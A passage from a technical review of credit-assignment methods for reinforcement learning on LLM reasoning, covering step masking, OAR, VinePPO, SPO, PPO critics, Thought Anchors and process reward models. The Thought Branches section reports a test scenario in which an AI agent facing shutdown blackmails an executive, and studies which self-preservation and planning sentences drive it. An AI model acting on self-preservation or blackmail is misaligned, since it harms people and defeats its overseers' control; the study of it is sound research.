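They then compared the wording of the critical and the low spans. Calculation chains, meaning linked equations of the form x = y = z, appeared in 28.3 percent of the critical spans and 2.5 percent of the low ones, making them 11.2 times as common in the critical spans. Still, more than 70 percent of the critical spans contained no calculation chain. Multiplication and division were 6.5 times as common in the critical spans as in the low ones, and phrases that set up an equation, such as "let x denote", were 0.37 times as common.

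Masking a longer span tended to produce a bigger fall in log-probability. The correlation between a span's length and the change in log-probability was −0.56, so length alone accounts for almost a third of the variation (r² = 0.31). Khandoga and colleagues attribute this to longer spans containing more reasoning, but masking longer spans also puts more padding into the text. A chain of equations is likely to be a long span, so some of the 11.2 may be an effect of length. Comparing calculation chains with other spans of the same length would show how much, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

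The ranking also depends on keeping the later text fixed. *Thought Anchors* (2025) had the model rewrite the solution from the step onward, and found that planning and backtracking steps mattered more than computation. These results needn't conflict, because a model can redo a missing multiplication only if it can keep writing.

The procedure scores the model's own answer, whether right or wrong, so spans in correct and incorrect solutions had nearly the same average score. The 6 percent difference is still statistically significant (p = 0.012) because there are so many spans.

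The same choice also makes it harder to interpret the 481 "distractors", the spans whose masking made the answer more likely. Distractors were more common in correct solutions, where they made up 4.9 percent of spans, than in incorrect ones, where they made up about 3.2 percent. Khandoga and colleagues call distractors harmful and report that 76.1 percent of them came from incorrect solutions, which they take as a sign that wordy or redundant reasoning goes with failure. But incorrect solutions supplied 83 percent of all the spans in the sample.

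It is also unclear whether these spans did any harm in the incorrect solutions. Masking them made a wrong answer more likely, so their presence had made it less likely. On these figures, only about 115 spans, or 0.8 percent of the sample, lowered the probability of a correct answer, which is a much weaker basis for the claim that uniform credit reinforces harmful content.

### The mango dishes

Khandoga and colleagues illustrate the scores with a GSM8K problem. A buffet has 36 dishes. Three contain mango salsa, a sixth contain fresh mango, and one contains mango jelly. Oliver avoids mango, but he can pick it out of two of the dishes with fresh mango. How many dishes can he eat? The model's solution is correct, and its nine spans have these scores:

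| Span | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Break down the problem step by step | 387 |
| Total dishes: 36 | 172 |
| Mango salsa: 3 | 211 |
| Fresh mango: ⅙ × 36 = 6 | 806 |
| Mango jelly: 1 | 183 |
| Total with mango: 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | 646 |
| Can pick the mango out of: 2 | 148 |
| 36 − 10 + 2 = 28 | 102 |
| Oliver can eat 28 dishes | 190 |

The two highest-scoring steps calculate 6 and 10, numbers the problem doesn't contain. Steps that restate facts from the problem score much lower, which makes sense because those facts are still in the problem when the step is removed.

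The subtraction that computes the answer ranks last. Khandoga and colleagues think this is because the step is mechanical, but it could also be because the closing sentence repeats the 28. Masking either line alone leaves the 28 visible in the other. Masking both together, as with steps 4 and 5 of the egg problem, would show whether the subtraction matters.

The opening phrase is harder to explain. "Break down the problem step by step" contains nothing about dishes, yet it has the third-highest score, nearly four times that of the subtraction. If the score measured only lost information, it would be near zero for this phrase. The padding may be disturbing the model, particularly at the start of a solution, where everything else comes after it. Khandoga and colleagues don't discuss this span. A simple check is to mask phrases that clearly carry no information and compare their scores with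 those of real steps, which should be much higher.

Nikankin and colleagues handle repeated answers more thoroughly. They first delete every sentence that states the answer or is enough on its own to produce it, which in the mango solution would remove both of the last two lines. Next, they discard everything after the point where the model can already answer. They then test the remaining sentences one at a time, permanently deleting each one if the model still answers correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text is still a reasonably probable continuation of the problem. The sentences left are the core that the model needs.

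The size of the core depends on the order of deletion. When gradients inside the model set the order, the core averaged between 18 and 31 percent of the sentences, depending on the model and dataset. A random order gave 22 to 33 percent. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged from the text which sentences mattered, the core was 31 to 43 percent, which is larger and therefore worse than with a random order. The procedure removes redundancy that single deletions can't reveal, but it gives each sentence a yes or no instead of a graded score. If two sentences contain the same result, it keeps whichever one it tries second.

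### Drops too large for a two-digit answer

The numbers in the mango table are far too large to be ordinary log-probabilities. With natural logarithms, a fall of 806 would mean the answer became about 10³⁵⁰ times less likely. A blind guess among 150,000 tokens has a log-probability of about −12, so two blind guesses total about −24. A model can give a token a lower probability than blind guessing would, but not hundreds of log units lower.

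The largest increase came in a problem about a cyclist, where masking a heading that introduced the next calculation raised the answer's log-probability by 633. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so with the heading in place it must have been −633 or lower, a chance of at most about 1 in 10²⁷⁵. This is strange because the model had just written that answer itself, under sampling settings that rule out improbable tokens.

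The paper doesn't explain the scale. If the values were multiplied by 100, 806 would stand for 8.06, which is believable, but 633 would stand for 6.33, which still means the model gave its own answer a probability of less than 0.2 percent. The code may have scored a longer stretch of text than the answer, or the wrong positions, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

If the cause is only a constant multiplier, the order of the spans within a solution is still valid, and the training weights are unaffected because Khandoga and colleagues rescale the scores in each solution to run from 0 to 1 before using them. If the code scored the wrong tokens, both the order and the weights may be wrong. In either case, the cut-offs at −500 and −50 are meaningless for other implementations. A useful check is to print the log-probability of the answer with the text intact before masking anything.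 For a short answer that the model has just written, it should usually be close to zero, and no span can then have a large positive change.

### Masking one token at a time

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, score every token. Their method, OAR, has two versions. OAR-P (P for perturbation) replaces one token with a special token such as padding, runs the network again, and compares the model's predictions for the answer before and after. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

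Iₜ = Σᵥ p(v) log [ p(v) / qₜ(v) ]

Here p is the distribution with the text intact, qₜ is the distribution with token t masked, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes v. The score is zero if the two distributions are identical, and positive otherwise.

Suppose masking a token in the egg problem lowers the probability of 72 from 0.98 to 0.90 and raises that of 62 from 0.02 to 0.10. The KL divergence is 0.051, and the answer-probability drop for 72 is 0.085. The answer-probability drop can also be zero when the KL divergence is large. Suppose the model instead starts with probabilities of 0.60 for 72, 0.38 for 62 and 0.02 for 82, and masking swaps the last two probabilities. The probability of 72 hasn't changed, so the answer-probability drop is zero, but the KL divergence is 1.06.

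Because the KL divergence has no sign, OAR-P doesn't distinguish a token that supports the answer from one that works against it. What it offers in return is a guarantee, which comes from Pinsker's inequality. For any set S of outcomes, such as all those that an answer checker would accept,

| p(S) − qₜ(S) | ≤ √( Iₜ / 2 )

If a token scores 0.0002, masking it can't change the probability of an accepted answer by more than 0.01, whichever answers the checker accepts. For a score of 0.02, the limit is 0.10. For scores of 2 or more, the limit is at least 1, so it doesn't restrict how much the probability can change.

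The guarantee is only that a low score rules out a large effect. The swap between 62 and 82 shows that a high score doesn't establish one. The guarantee also covers only one masked token at a time, so two copies of a number can still hide each other's effect. And it applies only to an answer given immediately after the fixed text, without further reasoning.

### Three definitions of the outcome

The formula doesn't specify which distribution p is. Li, Kang and colleagues tried three definitions. Two of them use logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token before converting them into probabilities.

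| Definition | What it uses | How it scores a token |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token logits | Logits at the last position | KL divergence |
| Answer-span mean logits | Logits averaged over all positions that predict the answer | KL divergence |
| Answer-span joint likelihood | Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | Fall in that average |

The joint likelihood is almost the same as Khandoga and colleagues' score. It averages over the answer's tokens instead of summing over them, but the answer's length is fixed within one solution, so the ranking would be identical. Of the three, mean logits did best and the joint likelihood did worst, both at picking out tokens whose substitution changed whether the answer was correct and in accuracy after training.

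Li, Kang and colleagues suggest that a single likelihood misses shifts elsewhere in the distribution. The swap between 62 and 82 is one such shift, although it wouldn't have changed the expected reward. The differences in accuracy were also small. On MATH-500, mean logits reached 78.4 percent and the joint likelihood 77.3 percent, a gap of five or six problems. The comparison has no error bars. These results are a reason to try mean logits, but not to dismiss the simpler joint likelihood.

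By Pinsker's inequality, a low score limits how much the probability of any set of outcomes under p can change. If the answer is a single token and p is the model's prediction for it, the accepted answers form such a set, so the limit applies to the chance of a correct answer. If the model writes 72 as two tokens, a distribution over the first token can't distinguish 72 from 78. The definition of p that did best averages the logits over several positions. No outcome in the resulting distribution corresponds to a complete answer, so a low score doesn't limit how much the chance of a correct answer can change.

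### Replacing the masks with a gradient

OAR-P needs a separate forward pass for every token. OAR-G (G for gradient) approximates the same information with one backward pass, the calculation that training normally uses to find out how each input affects a result. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network:

1. Compute the outcome distribution from the original embeddings.
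2. Add a little random noise to the embedding of every reasoning token, and compute the distribution again.
3. Take the KL divergence between the two distributions.
4. Compute the gradient of that divergence with respect to each token's embedding.
5. Multiply the gradient by the embedding, component by component, add up the products, and drop the sign.

The product in the last step estimates how much the divergence would change if the token's embedding shrank to zero, which is a gradual form of removal. The estimate assumes that the network responds linearly, which is reliable only for small changes, and shrinking an embedding to zero isn't a small change.

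The noise is needed because without it the two distributions would be identical, and the divergence would be at its minimum of zero, where every gradient is also zero. The scores therefore depend on the noise, and a second draw would give somewhat different numbers. Since the noise is applied to all the tokens at once, one token's score also partly reflects the noise on the others. Averaging over several draws would make the scores more stable but would require more passes.

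Both versions of OAR finish by taking log(1 + score) and rescaling the results within each solution, so that the lowest-scoring token gets 0 and the highest gets almost exactly 1. The rescaled scores can therefore only be compared within the same solution. If masking any single token barely affects the answer, as often happens in repetitive reasoning, the rescaling still stretches the tiny differences between scores across the whole range from 0 to 1.

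## Scoring a step by regenerating what follows

Value estimation discards the text after a step and uses the policy to generate new endings, whereas step removal keeps the original text.

A value is an average over everything the policy might write next, so in practice it has to be estimated. Researchers can either sample endings and count the correct ones or train a critic to predict the result without sampling. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the two approaches using VinePPO, a method they released in October 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

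### Sampling new endings

VinePPO scores a solution as follows:

1. Divide the solution into steps.
2. At the start of each step, feed the problem and the text so far back to the policy, and sample K continuations.
3. Check the final answers. The share that are correct is the estimated value at that point.
4. Subtract the estimate before each step from the estimate after it, and give the difference to every token in the step.

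As a formula, the estimate is

V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

where each R is the reward of one continuation. The estimate at the end of one step is also the estimate at the start of the next, and after the last step the reward itself is the value. A five-step solution therefore needs five sets of continuations, or 45 continuations with the default K of 9. VinePPO uses them only to estimate values and doesn't train on them. (Other methods turn the same counts into labels for training a process reward model.)

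With text, software can return to the middle of a solution by feeding the partial solution back into the model. Most reinforcement learning environments can't return to an intermediate state, which limited the 2015 "vine" variant of TRPO, which sampled values in the same way. Zhang notes that re-feeding a partial solution doesn't restore the model's full internal state, which can add some noise.

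In one of Kazemnejad and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find g(4), given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. The solution's second step sets out to find f(x) when x = 4, when it should find the x for which f(x) = 4. That step gets an advantage of −0.6. Every later step gets zero, including the one that states the wrong answer, −15, because the policy was already certain to fail by then. As in this example, most steps in their solutions have an advantage close to zero.

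### Results on MATH and GSM8K

The experiments used two open models, RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion), after ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions. Every method sampled the same number of training solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned PPO's settings extensively and used the same ones for VinePPO, so the two methods differ only in how they estimate values.

VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and three other methods. Its lead was wider on MATH, the harder dataset. There it matched PPO's best accuracy with about 9 times fewer updates for the small model and 2.8 times fewer for the large one, so it took less time overall even though each update was slower. It also generalised better, with higher test accuracy at any given training accuracy.

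Raising K from 1 to 3 to 9 improved the small model's accuracy each time, although even small values of K worked well. A single continuation (K = 1) can only give an estimate of 0 or 1, but the estimates are unbiased for any K, so their errors tend to average out over the many steps in a training run. This averaging doesn't make the score of an individual step more accurate.

### How many continuations a single score needs

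Let p be the true value before a step and q the true value after it. If the two estimates use separate sets of K continuations, the standard error of the step's advantage is

√( [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / K )

When two values are both near 0.5 and each is estimated from K continuations, the standard error of their difference is about √(0.5 / K). The error is 0.25 for K = 8, 0.07 for K = 100 and 0.05 for K = 200. Halving it takes four times as many continuations.

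For the egg problem, with the values assumed earlier, the errors are as follows:

| Step | True advantage | Standard error, K = 8 | Standard error, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restatement | 0 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 2. 6 × 4 = 24 | +0.20 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 3. 24 × 3 = 62 | −0.30 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 4. Check, giving 72 | +0.45 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 5. The total is 72 | +0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

With eight continuations at each point, only step 4 stands out clearly from the noise. The restatement's true advantage is zero, but its estimated advantage would be at least 0.25 above or below zero 44 percent of the time.

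The errors in neighbouring steps' advantages are also linked, because both advantages use the same estimate. If the estimate after step 2 comes out at 0.60 instead of 0.80, the advantage of step 2 falls from +0.20 to 0 and that of step 3 rises from −0.30 to −0.10. The error moves 0.20 of credit from step 2 to step 3 without changing the total. When several steps in a row have no effect, the errors in neighbouring advantages have a correlation of −0.5, so a spurious penalty tends to come next to a spurious bonus.

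This pattern also appears in another of Kazemnejad and colleagues' examples, where the problem is to write (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction. Rewriting the 2 as 14/7 scores −0.3, and the next step, which puts everything over 7, scores +0.4. They describe the two steps as neither meaningfully wrong nor insightful. A single underestimate of the value between the steps would produce these scores, although the model may really be prone to mistakes at that point.

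Picking the highest-scoring step makes the problem worse. If a solution has 20 steps that all leave the value at 0.5, the largest of the 20 estimated advantages is typically above 0.4 with K = 8. It is better to estimate the advantages of steps selected this way again, using fresh continuations.

Some points need more continuations than others. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) start with 128 and add 64 at a time until the 95 percent confidence interval extends no more than about 0.04 on either side, or until they reach 256. The first 128 are enough if the value is 0.05, but if it's 0.5, even 256 leave a margin of 0.06.

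### Fewer boundaries and shared beginnings

Longer solutions require more sampling because they have more steps and the continuations from each step are longer. *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this sampling by estimating values at fewer points. It chooses those points by looking for tokens that the policy could easily have written differently.

There is a simple reason why these are good places to look. Suppose the policy writes a certain token with probability p. The value before the token is an average over what could come next:

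V(before) = p × V(after this token) + (1 − p) × V(after any other token)

A token with probability p therefore has an advantage of at most 1 − p in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.99 changes the value by at most 0.01, so sampling both before and after it is of little use.

The version for short solutions, SPO-chain, marks every token whose probability is below a threshold and ends a segment after every five marked tokens, so a segment doesn't have to be a complete sentence or thought. With nine continuations per boundary, SPO-chain brought RhoMath to 56.7 percent on GSM8K, compared with 45.7 percent for GRPO. It also did better than VinePPO while estimating values at fewer points. Segments with two marked tokens worked slightly better than segments with five, and segments with 100 worked much worse.

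Part of SPO-chain's gain comes from restricting the policy update to the marked tokens. When Guo and colleagues added this restriction to GRPO, without segment values, accuracy rose from 45.7 to 53.6 percent. Segment values added about 9 points when SPO-chain and GRPO both trained on all tokens (55.0 against 45.7 percent), but only about 3 when both trained on the marked tokens alone.

For long solutions, SPO-tree arranges the samples in a tree. On GSM8K, it sampled six openings of 30 tokens, six continuations of 30 tokens for each opening, and six complete endings for each continuation, giving 216 solutions. An ending's value is its reward, and an earlier segment's value is the average value of the segments that directly follow it. A segment's advantage is its value minus the average value of the six segments sampled from the same point.

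This saves work in two ways. Every segment with a nonzero advantage can be used for training, whereas VinePPO discards its continuations. The solutions also share their beginnings, so the model generates 1,260 tokens instead of 12,960 to produce the first 60 tokens of all 216 solutions.

The tree also has weaknesses. The 36 endings that follow each opening pass through only six middle segments, so they can provide less information than 36 independent samples. On GSM8K, everything after the first 60 tokens gets the same credit, based on a single ending.

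Guo and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on MATH. With solutions limited to 2K tokens, the model scored 73.6 percent on MATH-500 when trained with SPO-tree and 62.0 percent when trained with GRPO. With 4K tokens, it scored 82.8 and 75.2 percent. With 32K tokens, the scores were nearly equal, at 84.8 and 84.0 percent, and the model before this training already scored 83.8. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the model learning to reach the answer in fewer tokens.

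### Where PPO's critic went wrong

A critic needs no continuations, because it predicts the value at every token in one pass. PPO turns these predictions into advantages with a formula called generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δₜ is the predicted value after token t minus the predicted value before it. For the last token, the actual reward replaces the predicted value after it. If λ is 0, the advantage is the difference between neighbouring predictions. If λ is 1, the later predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus the prediction before token t. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best for their PPO runs. With that setting, a critic that predicts the same value throughout a solution gives every token the same advantage, so credit is uniform again.

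The VinePPO paper tested the critic of the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH by sampling 256 continuations at each step and using the results as reference values. The critic was biased and often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never led to a correct answer, and low values to promising ones. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the reference rose gradually to 65 percent during training, while the share for VinePPO's estimates stayed between 70 and 90 percent.

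VinePPO's accuracy figure would be lower on difficult cases. Nine continuations can only give multiples of one ninth, so when the true value is 0.5, the closest possible estimates, 4/9 and 5/9, are both off by more than 0.05. Since so many estimates were accurate, most must have come from points where the value was close to 0 or 1.

A harder test was to choose the best of five possible next steps from the same point, where guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The critic did little better than that for most of the training run, while VinePPO's estimates usually identified the best step. Yet the critic's predictions accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the variation in values (an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9), which would normally indicate a well-trained critic. A critic can explain much of the variation just by recognising which problems are easy, but that doesn't help it rank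 five continuations of the same solution.

The critic also became less accurate later in the solution, while the sampled estimates became more accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the critic's training data, but later steps vary more. Later steps are easier to estimate by sampling because less remains uncertain.

### Critics since VinePPO

Li, Yan and colleagues found a similar problem, which they call value flattening, in newer models. They compared critic predictions with sampled values at 20 points in each of 64 solutions. The sampled values often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

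One cause they identify is the critic's training target. The critic learns to predict the final reward R, which is the same for every token in a solution. For predictions v₁ to v_T with average v̄, the loss is

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation in the predictions within a solution, even when that variation is correct. In the egg problem, the true values before the five steps are 0.60, 0.60, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.95, and the reward is 1. A critic that predicted these values perfectly would have a loss of 0.1225, while one that always predicted their average, 0.69, would have a loss of only 0.0961. The true values have the lowest expected loss over enough solutions, but a real training run has only a few solutions per problem. The other cause the paper identifies is that neighbouring tokens produce nearly identical updates, which pull their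 predictions together.

SP³O trains the critic at only three points, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through a solution, plus one near the end of long solutions. This reduced the critic's squared error at the three main points by 36, 11 and 21 percent. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 45.6 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks with SP³O, compared with 37.6 with ordinary PPO and 39.3 with GRPO. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gain over PPO was only 2 percentage points. Spacing seems to matter as much as the number of points, since the smaller model scored 36.6 percent when the critic was trained at three random points, slightly worse than with ordinary PPO. A penalty on variation can't explain that result by itself, because three random points limit the penalty as much as three fixed ones.

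Long solutions can also make PPO collapse. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes this to a badly initialised critic and to decay of the reward signal. GAE multiplies the final reward by λ once for every token between it and the token receiving credit. With λ = 0.95, only 0.6 percent of the reward is left after 100 tokens. The paper proposes training the critic before changing the policy, and using separate values of λ for the critic and the policy.

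λ can also depend on the length of the solution. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, use λ = 1 − 1/(1.5T) for a solution of T tokens, a rule from an earlier method called VAPO. With this rule, about half of the final reward still reaches the first token, however long the solution is.

Several papers from 2026 attribute unstable critics to the training recipe. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) trained a small model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a sound recipe should have reached nearly full reward. Setting λ to 0.99 was enough to make one variant of PPO unstable. *EasyPPO* (2026) found that a more stable critic had better explained variance and that the policy's reward kept rising. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) argues that the instability lessens when policy updates are small and have low variance. It also reports that a critic with frozen parameters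 can score unfinished solutions about as accurately as complete ones.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes the problem to the critic itself, finding that critics that predict a value in a single pass don't reliably improve as they get larger. A critic that reasons in writing first predicted values more accurately and ranked them more reliably. This result bears more closely on the weakness seen in Kazemnejad and colleagues' five-step test, but it requires the critic to generate text, which is the computation a critic is supposed to avoid.

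Shen and colleagues ran the largest experiments, training models with up to 397 billion parameters. They first trained the critic on solutions from both weak and strong policies, because the starting policy alone produced too few long, correct solutions to learn from. Their largest model averaged 87.3 percent over five benchmarks, compared with 85.1 for a modern version of GRPO. A 35-billion-parameter model averaged 80.5 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 76.4. Training for the smaller model, but not the largest, also used the critic to choose problems, so the smaller model's gain isn't entirely due to better credit assignment.

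Critics can therefore be useful in training at a scale where sampling from every step would take a lot of compute. But a better-trained policy doesn't show that the critic scored any particular step correctly. Sampled continuations are still the reference for checking individual step scores, as in Li, Yan and colleagues' tests.

### Replacing a sentence with a different one

An advantage compares a step with what the policy would usually write in its place, which often says the same thing. *Thought Anchors* instead estimates what would happen if the model wrote something different. Like step removal, this method removes the original sentence, but the model also regenerates everything that follows.

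For each sentence Sᵢ, the method samples 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 that start just before it. In the second set, the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ and then the rest of the solution. The method ignores any continuation in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ. To decide this, it converts sentences into vectors and counts two as different if their similarity is below the median for all pairs of sentences in the data. The importance of the sentence is then

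importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

A is the final answer when the sentence stays, A′ is the final answer when the model rewrites the sentence, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". As in OAR, D_KL is the KL divergence, here between the two distributions of final answers.

Leaving out the similar rewrites can change the result a great deal. Suppose the policy would repeat the sentence's meaning with probability p, and that the chance of success afterwards depends only on that meaning. The equation used for SPO then gives

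V(kept) − V(different) = advantage / (1 − p)

If the model would generate a sentence with the same meaning 90 percent of the time, an advantage of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of 0.5 between that sentence and alternatives with a different meaning. A predictable sentence can therefore have a tiny advantage even though the solution depends on it. Comparing the sentence only with those alternatives would reveal the larger difference, but only about ten of the 100 rewrites would count, so the estimate would be noisy.

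*Thought Anchors* applied this to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, using ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, had the highest importance, ahead of sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

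When the model had to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations caused the largest changes in the answer instead. A model that can keep writing will usually redo a missing calculation, because the plan already calls for it, but a different plan may lead to different calculations.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by counting four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The expected accuracy falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model switches to converting the number to decimal first, and the expected accuracy rises sharply. Forcing an immediate answer does not reveal the importance of this sentence, because the model has only chosen a method and hasn't calculated anything yet.

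The paper also tested a form of step removal by blocking all later tokens from attending to a sentence and measuring how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed, with the text fixed. These effects correlated with those found by resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Perfect agreement isn't expected, because blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect, while resampling also includes its effect through everything the model writes in between. But the correlation is too low for one method to replace the other. The paper used only ten problems, chosen because the model's answers to them varied, so its ranking of sentence types may not hold elsewhere.

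### When the removed content comes back

A rewritten sentence doesn't always remove the original idea, because the model may write it again a few lines later. The original sentence then looks unimportant, even if the answer depends on what it says. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how persistent an idea is by removing it repeatedly:

1. Resample the solution from the target sentence onward.
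2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the target.
3. If it's similar enough, add one to the count and resample from that sentence.
4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or when the count reaches a set limit.

The final count is the sentence's resilience. The revised importance, which they call counterfactual++, uses only solutions in which the idea never returns:

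importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a test scenario in which an AI agent reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They wanted to find which sentences in the reasoning lead the agent to blackmail him. They took 20 responses that ended in blackmail from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

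Under the original measure, all types of sentence had roughly the same importance. Under the revised measure, sentences about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that formed a plan scored higher. The self-preservation sentences also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences are more likely to be rationalisations than causes of the blackmail, though they don't consider the result definitive.

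The revised measure is prone to selection bias, however, because it selects solutions partly by what follows the rewritten sentence. In the egg problem, step 4 first states the correct total, 72. If the measure keeps only solutions in which 72 never appears again, none of them can end with the correct answer. Step 4 would then get a very high score, even if the model could easily have found the total another way. The measure is therefore better suited to plans and motives than to intermediate results that must reappear in the answer.

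*Thought Branches* also gives a reason for caution about artificial edits, such as the padding and altered numbers used in step removal. In the blackmail scenario, inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns changed the outcome little, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at the same point had much larger effects. The evidence from mathematics is less clear. Handwritten insertions had no effect on the text immediately after them in 9 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for the model's own sentences.

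### Importance is not an advantage

Like the scores in OAR-P, both importance measures are unsigned. Suppose half of the solutions that keep a sentence end in 72 and half in 62, while replacing the sentence raises the share of 72 to 90 percent. The sentence is harmful, but its importance is 0.37. If the share of 72 is instead 90 percent with the sentence and 50 percent after replacing it, the sentence is helpful and its importance is 0.51. Training on these numbers as if they were advantages would reinforce both the harmful and the helpful sentence.

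The measures also count changes between wrong answers, such as the earlier swap between 62 and 82. Counting these changes is useful for explaining why the model gave a particular answer, but not for dividing up an outcome reward.

Sampling noise also affects the two measures differently. The estimated advantage of a useless step is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averages zero. Importance is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so noise can only push the estimate for a useless step upward. With five common answers and 100 solutions on each side, that estimate would average about 0.04. It can be infinite if an answer appears among the rewritten solutions but never among the others, unless the software adjusts the counts.

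A signed score is possible when there are only two outcomes. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model decide whether to interview job applicants. They defined the effect of a sentence as

effect(Sᵢ) = p(yes | text up to and including Sᵢ) − p(yes | text before Sᵢ)

This is the advantage, with "correct" in place of "yes". The study sampled one continuation from every sentence in hundreds of solutions, grouped sentences with similar meanings, and averaged the effects within each group. For one résumé, sentences like "But the question is whether to interview" raised the chance of a yes by 4.9 percentage points. Detecting such a small effect for a single sentence would take hundreds of continuations on each side. Averaging over a group can detect it with one continuation per sentence, but the score then describes the group and may be wrong for any one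 sentence in it.

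## Scoring a step with a process reward model

A trained process reward model scores every step of a solution without deleting text or sampling new endings. The difficult work is producing the labels used to train it. The model learns to reproduce those labels, so its scores can only measure what the labels measure.

### From labelled steps to a score

To build a process reward model, developers collect problems with known answers, sample solutions from one or more language models, divide them into steps, and label each step. They then train a network to predict the labels. For their first models, Zhang and colleagues started with about 500,000 problems and six to eight solutions to each, which they split at double line breaks. They took a language model tuned for mathematics and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with two small layers that output a single number.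 The number at the last token of step k is that step's score, pₖ. If the label cₖ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, training minimises

loss = − Σₖ [ cₖ log pₖ + (1 − cₖ) log(1 − pₖ) ]

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained only the new scoring layer for three passes over the data, then trained the whole network for one more pass.

Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first one labelled wrong, reasoning that the validity of later steps no longer matters. With accurate labels, this would discard step 4 of the egg solution, the check that finds the multiplication error. The training data would then contain few examples of a model correcting itself.

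Choosing between complete solutions requires one score for each, usually the product or the minimum of its step scores. Suppose a process reward model gives the five steps of the egg solution 0.98, 0.97, 0.05, 0.96 and 0.97. The product is 0.04 and the minimum is 0.05, so both methods reject the solution because of step 3. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the solution contains no errors. But the product also falls as solutions get longer. If every step scores 0.97, the product is 0.86 for five steps and 0.54 for 20. The minimum is 0.97 in both cases, but it depends only on the lowest-scoring step.

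### People, continuations and judges

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. It contains about 800,000 labelled steps from solutions to MATH problems. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) credits that work with first showing that a model trained on step labels could choose among several solutions much better than one trained on outcomes. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so later projects looked for ways to label steps automatically.

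Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, replaced the annotators with Monte Carlo continuations. A language model called the completer writes several endings from each step, and the step's label is based on the share that reach the correct answer. The usual rule is to label the step correct if at least one ending succeeds.

OmegaPRM (2024) saves work by using binary search to look only for the first wrong step. In a 16-step solution with a wrong answer, it samples endings from step 8. If any ending reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the later half; otherwise, it moves to the earlier half. Four rounds narrow 16 steps down to one.

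Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, noticed that first errors tend to come early in hard problems and late in easy ones. They therefore start the search earlier for hard problems and later for easy ones, which reduces three rounds to two in their example. In either kind of binary search, if the completer happens to repair an error at the midpoint, the search moves past the error, never returns, and labels every earlier step "correct".

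The third source is a judge, a large language model that takes the problem and the solution as input and labels each step valid or invalid. It needs no sampled endings, but if it misses an error, the process reward model will be trained to treat that step as valid.

### The Qwen team's comparison

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared all three sources of labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge, and its labels covered the same 860,000 solutions as the Monte Carlo labels. The human labels came from PRM800K, which contains different solutions. The team also trained a model on Math-Shepherd's published data.

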